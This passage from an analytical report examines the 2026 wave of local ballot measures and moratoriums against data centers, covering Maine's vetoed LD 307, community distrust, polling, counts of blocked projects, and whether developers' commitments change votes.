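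Adding the four missing towns to Ballotpedia's 41 gives 45, the same total that Redbud's tracker showed on election night. By then, restrictions had won 33 contests, led in six and lost in Harwood, and five contests had no results, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections*. A count of 43 out of 44 would fit that list with one result still missing. Every count shows exactly one industry win, though the totals may match partly by luck, since the trackers could differ on other measures too.

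Two of the strictest measures were in Alhambra, California, and Edgewater, Florida. Alhambra's Measure DB prohibits data centers within the city, and about 82% of voters supported it, according to *Voters Reject Data Centers In 40 Of 41 Ballot Measures* (Williams, 2026). Edgewater's measure, which won about 77% of the vote, amended the city charter so that nobody may approve, build, expand or operate a new data center there. A charter amendment is harder to undo than an ordinance because the council would normally need voter approval to repeal it.

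Alhambra had a much closer example than Maine in neighboring Monterey Park, which by early April had already scheduled its own vote on amending the city's land-use plan to prohibit data centers.

The results in Ohio were similarly lopsided. Measures in Sunbury, Pataskala, Urbana, Granville and Trenton each passed with more than 70% of the vote, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026). Some of Ohio's measures rejected an existing project, while others were preemptive.

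Forty wins out of 41 is a poor estimate of how the average American town would vote. According to Mahoney, more than half of the measures began as citizen initiatives, so votes were more likely to happen where opponents were numerous and organized. In Joplin, Missouri, opponents collected only about 2,800 of the roughly 5,000 signatures they needed, so the question never reached the ballot. Boulder City, Nevada, is a better test because the city itself put the question to voters, who refused to add data centers to the approved uses for the Eldorado Valley Transfer Area.

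### Are local rules harder on developers than a state law?

Aton argues that local politics is harder for the largest data center companies to navigate than state politics. Opponents have a better chance of swaying a town council than a legislature. Each new set of rules adds time and expense, and a company that wants to influence those rules has to lobby hundreds of local governments.

The argument is stronger for a company building in many states at once than for a developer who needs a single site. Suppose ten towns in a state have enough land and grid capacity for a large data center, and four of them adopt a moratorium. The developer can still negotiate with the other six, whereas a statewide pause would rule out all ten. But a company planning 30 sites in 15 states has to learn the rules in every town it considers, and those rules may change while it is negotiating.

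Suitable sites are also scarce, so where bans are matters more than how many there are. Sanford's 91-day pause had more effect than a permanent ban would have in a town where no developer wants to build, because it delayed a real project.

Local approval can also be less secure than a state permit. In Wilmington, Ohio, officials rezoned four parcels for a proposed $6 billion data center. Opponents needed 1,122 valid signatures to force a referendum and filed 1,529, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. In November, voters rejected all four rezonings. In Janesville, Wisconsin, voters must now approve any development costing more than $450 million on a former General Motors site, even if the council supports it.

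A town that tries to regulate data centers can end up with no rules. Mason, Michigan, passed an ordinance, but residents who thought it too weak petitioned for a referendum. The council repealed the ordinance in March instead of waiting for the vote. Mayor Russell Whipple said a referendum would have suspended the rules for five months and prevented the council from replacing them.

In 2025, the law firm Nixon Peabody recommended an "energy-first" approach to choosing data center sites. In May 2026, the firm told clients in *data center siting strategies* (2026) that the choice now depended on regulatory, political and community risks as well as access to power.

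But local governments are easier to defeat in court. Hill County, Texas, dropped its moratorium after a lawsuit. In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled in March that residents could not force a vote on a data center's tax incentives. A legislature can also take away local powers, as West Virginia's did for certain projects. Local rules are less predictable for developers than a state moratorium but easier to avoid. A developer with money for lawyers and several possible sites would probably prefer to deal with towns.

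### Did towns act because of Maine's vote?

The earliest local ballot measures came before Mills's veto, although MultiState wrote that communities across the country were turning to ballot measures following it. On April 7, a week before LD 307 passed, voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, approved a measure that Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026) called first-of-its-kind. It requires voter approval before the city creates a special tax district with a base value of $10 million or more, or with project costs above that amount. Cities use these districts to pay for development out of the extra property tax it generates. The vote was 2,710 to 1,371, or 66% to 34%.

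Petitions for two other local ballot votes were filed before the Maine House first voted on its moratorium on March 26. In Frederick County, Maryland, opponents of a rezoning submitted 24,053 signatures on March 19, and election officials accepted 21,029, more than the 15,611 required. Wilmington's petition followed on March 20.

Most of the year's ballot measures came later, however. On April 7, Ballotpedia listed only five for 2026, including Port Washington's. By November, voters had decided 47, 41 of them on election day and six earlier. Maine may have encouraged some of them, but the timing is just as consistent with campaigns that were already growing.

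Ohio accounts for 21 of the 41 November measures, and their origins are easier to trace. In March the state's attorney general let a campaign begin collecting signatures for a statewide ban on data centers above 25 MW. Ballotpedia had consulted the text by March 17, three days before Maine's committee reported out its moratorium. None of the November measures was statewide, but voters in four Ohio cities, including Conneaut and Defiance, approved bans with the same 25 MW threshold (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*).

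The group Conserve Ohio also helped leaders in many of these communities draft their ballot language, according to the Times Republican's *Voters across the country reject data centers* (2026), so any shared wording in Ohio probably came from Ohio campaigners. Grove City's measure does use LD 307's 20 MW figure, but as one of three triggers for a public vote. The other two, 50 acres of land and 500,000 gallons of water a day, do not appear in Maine's bill.

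The case for Maine's influence is much stronger inside the state. Westbrook's mayor, David Morse, said the failure of the state moratorium "left a lot of municipalities" asking whether to do something locally. Richard Ellis, a Brunswick councilor, called the veto a "travesty" and described the towns' measures as "kind of a stopgap" until the legislature could return to the issue. Both were explaining decisions they were helping to make, so their remarks are better evidence of cause than any remark by a legislator in New York or Minnesota.

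Sachs went further and said communities would not have had the conversation without the bill and "these projects coming out of the woodwork". She had an interest in crediting her own bill, but she also identified a way it could have had an effect. Developers' secret plans became public during the debate, so residents learned what might be built near them. Proposals such as Sanford's might have led to local pauses even without LD 307, though probably in fewer towns.

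In Maine, the vote and the veto together caused local action. The veto was the more immediate cause, since a statewide moratorium would have left most towns with little reason to adopt their own. Nationally, local action began before Maine's vote and mostly took the place of state pauses that legislatures refused to pass.

The local votes could still lead to action by state governments. Ruddock reported that Georgia's governor-elect, Keisha Lance Bottoms, and Hannah Pingree in Maine both want to pause data center construction across their states. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa defeated Abbott after calling on him to impose a moratorium until the legislature could meet. Texas counties generally lack the zoning powers that towns in Maine and Ohio used, so opponents there depend more on the state. A pause in Texas or Georgia would stop far more construction than LD 307 or all 29 of Maine's local measures.

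## Lost community trust as a limit on building data centers

Votes like those of November 2026 affect where companies can build data centers and may also affect how many get built. In April, Suhail Tayeb argued in *The Data Center Debate Is Missing the Point*, an article in the property trade paper Commercial Observer, that public opposition was already holding the industry back. He said data centers had met their "first real constraint", which was trust rather than capital or demand. Tayeb teaches real estate at New York University and directs the Center for the Sustainable Built Environment.

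Tayeb's opening example was Maine's moratorium, which he treated as law. The veto proved him wrong about that, but his argument doesn't depend on Maine. It has four parts:

1. Developers keep their plans secret and leave residents' questions about bills, water, noise and jobs unanswered, so residents stop trusting them.
2. Distrustful residents organize.
3. Organized opponents stop or delay enough projects to limit construction.
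4. Binding commitments on costs, water and local benefits would win back consent.

Community opposition clearly stops data center projects, but it is less certain that secrecy is the main reason for the opposition, that opposition slows the industry as a whole, or that commitments would change many votes.

### How the industry describes the problem

Property brokers, who earn fees when data centers are leased or sold, largely share Tayeb's view of the risk. CBRE's *State of the Market* for the first half of 2026 describes community engagement as a constraint "on par with power procurement". Andy Cvengros, who co-leads the US data center business at JLL, a rival broker, called community acceptance "the defining challenge for this next phase of growth", according to Facilities Management Advisor.

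The Data Center Coalition opposed LD 307, warning of lost investment, jobs and tax revenue. Tayeb thinks such arguments fail locally because residents want to know what will happen to their own bills and water. He also thinks the industry defends all data centers as if they were alike, so people judge much smaller sites by the largest AI campuses. Tony McDonald, the developer in Jay, made a similar complaint about LD 307.

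Some of the industry's communications advisers also want developers to be more open. One of them, Waitkunas, called in Bisnow's *'Playing Catch-Up'* for more transparency, better outreach, and an outside group to run national messaging for the industry. Tayeb would agree about transparency, but he has little faith in messaging and wants terms that a community can enforce.

### Secrecy and nondisclosure agreements

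In a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), local officials promise to keep a developer's information confidential. The Uptime Institute (2026) describes NDAs as common in the early stages of large projects and explains why developers want them. Secrecy protects commercial information, but it can also help a developer get a cheaper site or a bigger subsidy, or play one town off against another. Some of the developer's benefit therefore comes at the town's expense, which gives residents a sensible reason to object.

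*Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (Gutierrez, 2026), a study for the climate company Carbon Direct, provides the most detailed evidence that secrecy causes opposition. It covers 46 AI data centers that opponents stopped or stalled between January 2024 and May 2026, including the Bates Mill project in Maine. For seven of them, Gutierrez collected nearly 500 documents and sorted the opponents' arguments by theme with the help of a language model. Lack of transparency came up in all seven cases and was the leading complaint in four.

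In Franklin Township, Indiana, Google concealed its involvement for nearly six months by using a shell company called Deep Meadow Ventures. A public radio reporter identified Google from public records in July 2025, and crowds were soon chanting "Sellouts!" at officials. Google withdrew its proposal in September, minutes before the deciding vote. In Peculiar, Missouri, the Board of Aldermen approved a rezoning 6 to 0 in April 2024, then voted unanimously six months later to remove data centers from the town's zoning code. Gutierrez attributes that reversal to a nondisclosure agreement between the developer, the city and an unnamed future occupant.

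Data Center Watch, a group that tracks opposition to data centers, describes the Peculiar case differently. Its 2025 report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, lists the opponents' concerns as the project's appearance, noise and effect on property values, and does not mention an NDA. Both accounts may be right, since Gutierrez also lists noise and property values, but it is hard to tell from the public record which complaint changed the aldermen's minds.

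Residents can suspect a secret deal where none exists. Opponents in Monroe County, Georgia, complained about an NDA that turned out to concern a different Google project, and the county had publicly refused to sign it. Developers with nothing to hide may be distrusted because of the industry's reputation. That would support Tayeb's view that trust is an industry-wide problem, but it would also mean that a single developer might not gain much trust by being open.

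The main weakness of Gutierrez's study is that every project in it ran into trouble. If NDAs are standard practice, many completed data centers must have had one too. To show that secrecy makes failure more likely, Gutierrez would have to compare how often secretive and open projects succeed. Gutierrez acknowledges that the data cannot support causal claims. Carbon Direct also carries out community impact analyses, so it stands to gain if developers want more of them.

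Opponents mention water more often than secrecy. Gutierrez cites the research service Heatmap Pro, whose analysis of press coverage found that water came up in more than 40% of contested projects in 2025, ahead of energy use and electricity prices.

### What opponents tell pollsters

National polls also suggest that most opposition to data centers starts for reasons other than a developer's behavior. In Gallup's March 2026 survey, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, 71% of adults opposed a local data center, including 48% who strongly opposed one. In April, Gallup asked people to explain their views in their own words. Half of the opponents mentioned data centers' use of resources, with 18% naming water and 18% energy. Another 16% mentioned pollution, including noise. About a fifth cited quality of life, and a similar share cited costs such as higher bills. Most of the rest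 objected to AI itself. Secrecy is not among the main reasons Gallup reports.

However, Gallup asked about a hypothetical data center, so the opposition it found could not have come from distrust of a particular developer. Secrecy could still lead a resident with vague doubts to attend every council meeting. But most Americans would oppose a data center before its developer had done anything wrong, and complete openness from the start would not remove their concerns about water and energy.

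Later surveys each found a majority opposed, but the size of that majority varied. They include the University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, and a Heatmap Pro poll reported by TechRadar.

| Survey | When in 2026 | Sample | Opposed to a local data center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | March 2–18 | Adults | 71% |
| Annenberg, first survey | Ended in March | Not given here | 49% |
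| University of Virginia | Published June 17 | More than 3,200 adults | 65% |
| Annenberg, second survey | June 16–July 19 | 1,320 adult citizens | 61% |
| Heatmap Pro | Mid-August | 2,045 registered voters | 75% |

Gallup's figure was 22 points above Annenberg's in the same month, and at least part of the gap probably comes from how they worded their questions and answer choices. Gallup (2026) asked about "the construction of a data center in your area to support artificial intelligence" and offered four answers, none neutral. Only 3% of respondents gave no opinion. The University of Virginia asked a similar question but offered "no opinion" as an answer. A trend within one survey is therefore more reliable than a comparison between two. In Annenberg's surveys, opposition rose 12 points in four months.

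Annenberg's results also cast some doubt on AFP's view, in Digital Journal's *'We're not for sale'* (2026), that the November votes were a sign of anger over the AI boom. Opposition to local data centers rose sharply in Annenberg's surveys, but the share of Americans who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at 68%. A growing dislike of AI would probably have changed both figures. Dislike of AI may still explain part of the opposition that was already there, especially since Gallup and the University of Virginia both mentioned AI in their questions. A poll that left AI out of the question for half the sample would show how much of the opposition it explains.

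People also dislike living near large industrial projects in general. In Gallup's March survey, 53% opposed a nuclear plant in their area. Gallup has asked that question since 2001, and opposition has never exceeded 63%. Data centers are less popular than nuclear plants, but any project of their size would probably face much of the same resistance.

### From distrust to organized opposition

Opponents have organized quickly. Data Center Watch counted 142 groups in 24 states in its 2025 report. Fortune (2026) reported that the number rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 by the end of March. It then barely grew, reaching 843 in the second quarter, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Groups were active in every state but Hawaii.

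Those figures suggest that the big increase came before Maine's final vote on April 14. Maine could still have had some influence, since existing groups could have gained members or confidence. The 2025 count also included groups opposed to power plants or transmission lines, so it measures more than hostility to data centers.

TechSpot notes that some local governments were considering moratoriums before receiving any permit applications, as Dover-Foxcroft did in Maine. With no local developer to distrust, residents may have lost trust because of what they read about developers elsewhere, or they may simply not want a data center.

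Opponents' success seems to depend partly on where they live. The median household income around Gutierrez's 46 projects was about $82,000, slightly above the national figure of $77,000. Only two projects were in areas that the federal Environmental Protection Agency would flag for their share of low-income residents, and only four were in areas it would flag for their share of people of color. Poorer communities may distrust developers just as much but have fewer lawyers, fewer established civic groups and less free time. If so, projects are canceled mostly where residents have the means to fight them.

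Candidates in several states blamed election defeats on their support for a data center, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026). They may have been wrong about why they lost, but a council member who believes them has a reason to vote against one.

### Where the $64 billion figure comes from

Articles about the backlash often cite a figure from Data Center Watch's 2025 report, that opponents have blocked or delayed $64 billion of data centers. McGuireWoods used the figure in August 2026 and attributed it to bans and restrictions adopted by more than 100 local governments, but many of those governments acted after the report's research ended in March 2025.

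Data Center Watch compiled the total from local news, government filings, petitions and social media. It counted $18 billion of blocked projects, meaning ones that officials had refused or developers had withdrawn, and $46 billion of delayed ones that developers were still pursuing. Three projects made up about $50.7 billion, or nearly 80% of the total:

- the $24.7 billion Digital Gateway in Prince William County, Virginia, which faced lawsuits
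- a $14 billion project by the developer Tract near Buckeye, Arizona
- a $12 billion project in Culpeper County, Virginia, which was inactive but had not been finally rejected

The Tract project accounts for more than three-quarters of the blocked total, but Tract announced a similar project in the same area a few months after withdrawing the first. Data Center Watch treats a new proposal on a nearby site as a separate project, so the original $14 billion stayed on the blocked list. Some of the delayed projects had won important approvals. Powhatan County, Virginia, had approved a $3 billion campus in October 2024, but the campus still needed power lines that opponents might fight.

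The engineering consultancy Exponent (2025) pointed out that permitting and regulatory changes caused many of the delays. It also wrote that local groups had not opposed several of the large projects. That seems wrong about Tract's project, since Data Center Watch describes residents pressing officials to refuse the rezoning. Data Center Watch itself warned that blaming opposition alone would oversimplify.

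The figure was soon out of date in any case. Data Center Watch counted $98 billion of blocked or delayed projects in the second quarter of 2025 alone. Fortune (2026) gives its total for the whole year as 48 projects worth $156 billion, and Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* reports about $130 billion in the first three months of 2026. (The same summary says Maine "came within one House vote" of a ban, which can only mean one roll call, because the override fell 20 votes short.)

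Relae, formerly Carbon Direct, estimated that opponents stopped 16 projects worth $64 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven projects a year earlier (McLaren, 2026, *Data center cancellations double*). Another organization's earlier estimate was also $64 billion, but the match is a coincidence. *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) gives Relae's total since 2024 as $271 million, which must be an error, probably for $271 billion.

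Counts of canceled projects are much lower than counts that include delays. Heatmap Pro found 25 projects canceled in 2025, which together would have used at least 4,700 MW, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026).

| Period | Counted by | What it includes | Projects | Value or size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research from May 2024 to March 2025 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | Not given here | $64 billion |
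| 2025 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | At least 48 | $156 billion |
| 2025 | Heatmap Pro | Canceled | At least 25 | At least 4,700 MW |
| January 2024 to May 2026 | Carbon Direct | AI projects stopped or stalled | 46 | $137–172 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 | $130 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
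| Third quarter of 2026 | Relae | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion |

These rows can't be added together, because the lists overlap and a delayed project may appear in several quarters. Data Center Watch's total fell by nearly half in the second quarter, when Maine's legislature passed LD 307, so the vote did not cause an immediate national increase in blocked projects.

Relae's latest figures suggest that local officials have themselves become more willing to reject projects. In the third quarter of 2026, officials denied seven projects and blocked four more with zoning bans, while developers withdrew only five. In Gutierrez's earlier set, withdrawals outnumbered denials and zoning bans two to one. The numbers are small, but they fit a year in which supporting a data center became politically riskier.

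### How much construction opponents have prevented

ConstructConnect's *Gallup Survey Finds Local Opposition to Data Centers as U.S. Construction Surges* (2026) reports that work began on $46.5 billion of data centers in the first three months of 2026. Data Center Watch's total for blocked and delayed projects in the same period was nearly three times as large. But developers' announced totals can cover several phases and years of investment, including expensive computer equipment, so the two figures probably don't measure the same thing.

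Measured in megawatts, however, cancellations look small next to construction. JLL counted 66,000 MW under construction across North America in mid-2026, and customers had already committed to 95% of it. Heatmap Pro counted 4,700 MW canceled in 2025, equal to about 7% of the capacity under construction. The true share is probably higher, because developers never disclosed the size of many canceled projects.

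Neither comparison shows what proportion of proposals fail. TechSpot reports that the 45 projects affected in the second quarter were more than half of the large projects Data Center Watch began tracking in that period. Opposition would be a severe limit if that share were typical of all proposals, but it may not be, because a group that looks for opposition is more likely to notice contested projects than uncontested ones.

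The industry as a whole was still growing. CBRE found a record 7,481 MW under construction in the eight main North American markets in the first half of 2026, up 24.8%. Local opposition did not seem to deter investors. Fortune reported that residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data center and that construction began weeks later. CBRE lists the same project among the year's notable deals because its developers secured $16 billion in construction loans.

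Most data centers under construction won approval before the backlash peaked, so record construction does not prove that opposition is harmless. A project that a council rejected in 2026 might not have opened until 2028. If Tayeb is right, fewer new projects should start over the next two years.

Developers can also build elsewhere. CBRE reports that Atlanta overtook Northern Virginia as the busiest construction market, with 52.3% more capacity under construction than a year earlier, while land and permitting constraints slowed Virginia's growth. According to Steele's *Data center demand exceeds expectations*, newer markets now account for 77% of JLL's construction pipeline. Bisnow describes a consulting service from the firm Milldam that scans social media and local politics to help developers avoid areas with entrenched opposition. Given Gutierrez's findings on income, avoiding those areas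 could push data centers toward poorer communities without increasing trust in the industry.

### Power and equipment as rival limits

A shortage of power was already slowing data center construction before community trust became a constraint. CBRE (2026) attributed a dip in activity at the end of 2025 to power-related delays. The Real Deal (2026), a property publication, named power as one of the biggest causes of that decline but also blamed zoning disputes. It reported that projects under construction in Northern Virginia had fallen by 29%. CBRE calls power supply and infrastructure delivery time "the most decisive factors" in choosing a site, even in the report that puts community engagement on par with power.

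Channel Dive reports that equipment shortages and limited grid capacity have also restricted construction. CBRE found that waits for electrical and cooling equipment now affect existing buildings too, where some conversions to liquid cooling are taking more than six months longer than planned.

Analysts disagree about how many projects are late and why. The data company Sightline Climate estimated in February that up to half of the world's data centers due in 2026 could face delays, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Up to 11,000 MW of that capacity showed no sign of construction, although a data center typically takes 12 to 18 months to build. Axios listed power, equipment and local opposition together as causes. The research firm SemiAnalysis disputed such claims about American data centers, saying some sites were late but others were on schedule.

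Limited grid access and public opposition are hard to separate as causes of delay. A data center may wait years for power because residents are fighting the transmission line or substation it needs, and trackers could reasonably list that delay under either cause. Denning (2026) likewise writes in *Backyard Data Centers Can Puncture AI Resistance* that developers struggle to connect to the grid and, "not unrelatedly", to people.

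Building a private power plant to avoid relying on the grid can increase local opposition to a data center. In Pittsylvania County, Virginia, the developer Balico proposed a large data center with its own 3,500 MW gas plant, which would have spared it a wait for grid power. Three days before the county's vote in April 2025, an environmental law group released a Harvard study estimating that the plant's pollution would cause $625 million in healthcare costs. Residents cited the study repeatedly, and health concerns about the plant became one of the main reasons people opposed the project. The county supervisors rejected the rezoning 6 to 1.

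### Whether commitments change votes

The most prominent commitment of 2026 was about electricity. In his State of the Union address in February, President Trump announced a "rate payer protection pledge" and demanded that large technology companies supply their own power, according to The Real Deal. A voluntary pledge falls short of what Tayeb wants because households whose bills rise can't enforce it. Large-load tariffs come closer, since regulators can hold companies to them.

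The pledge does not seem to have reassured the public, since Annenberg recorded its 12-point rise in opposition over the following months, though many respondents may never have heard of the pledge. Even a fully enforced promise on bills would address only some objections, because only about a fifth of the opponents in Gallup's survey gave economic reasons. Companies that build gas plants to supply their own power may also face the same opposition as Balico.

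Companies have made less progress on their promises of openness. Innis (2026) reports in *To NDA Or Not To NDA Your Data Center Proposal?* that some were "thinking twice" about NDAs by May. But in Texas, few developers were willing to let the grid operator publish their answers to its audit, perhaps because they feared helping competitors.

San Marcos, Texas, offers the clearest test of whether binding promises can overcome local opposition to a data center. Opponents of a $1.5 billion project there worried about its effect on an aquifer and a spring-fed river, and it failed to win enough city council votes in August 2025. The developer returned with stronger legal commitments on water use, which had been the main complaint. The council rejected the project again in February 2026, by 5 to 2, after more than 130 public comments.

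Gutierrez would say the offers of benefits came too late. In every case in the study that reached formal permitting, opponents had organized and settled on their main argument before the first public hearing. After that, residents saw offers as concessions made under pressure. Gutierrez therefore advises developers to agree on benefits before they apply, and to let the community check that it receives them.

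The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is thin because the study includes no successful projects. Tract's experience offers some support. When the company returned to the Buckeye area, it spoke to local officials first and won the mayor's backing. But it also chose a different site, near an airport, which may have mattered more. In Henrico County, Virginia, the developer DC Blox responded to complaints by proposing a smaller building farther from homes, on land that didn't need rezoning. The change may have pleased the neighbors, but it also meant the company needed fewer approvals.

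An agreement with one set of officials may not last. King George County, Virginia, approved a $6 billion Amazon project and a performance agreement in December 2023. Voters had already elected a new board, which decided within months to renegotiate. In Jay, the developer had the town's support, but Maine's legislature still did not exempt the project from the moratorium.

Direct payments might persuade more people than promises. The University of Virginia researchers asked people who did not support a local data center what one-time tax rebate would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000. About 17% of respondents were already in favor, so if half of the others accepted that sum, support would rise to roughly 59%. The researchers estimated that paying every resident of a median-sized county would cost $240 million. That is 1.5% of the price of the Saline project but 44% of the $550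 million planned for Jay, so only the largest developers could easily afford it.

People may not do what they tell pollsters they would. Of the non-supporters, 22% wanted more than $1 million or would refuse any amount, which is more than enough people to force a referendum, as opponents did in Wilmington, Ohio.

Pennsylvania may soon provide better evidence, because developers there can now choose whether to sign the state's binding agreement. Developers need local approval whether or not they sign, so researchers will be able to compare how towns vote on the two groups' projects. Researchers will have to account for the possibility that developers who sign were already better at dealing with their neighbors.
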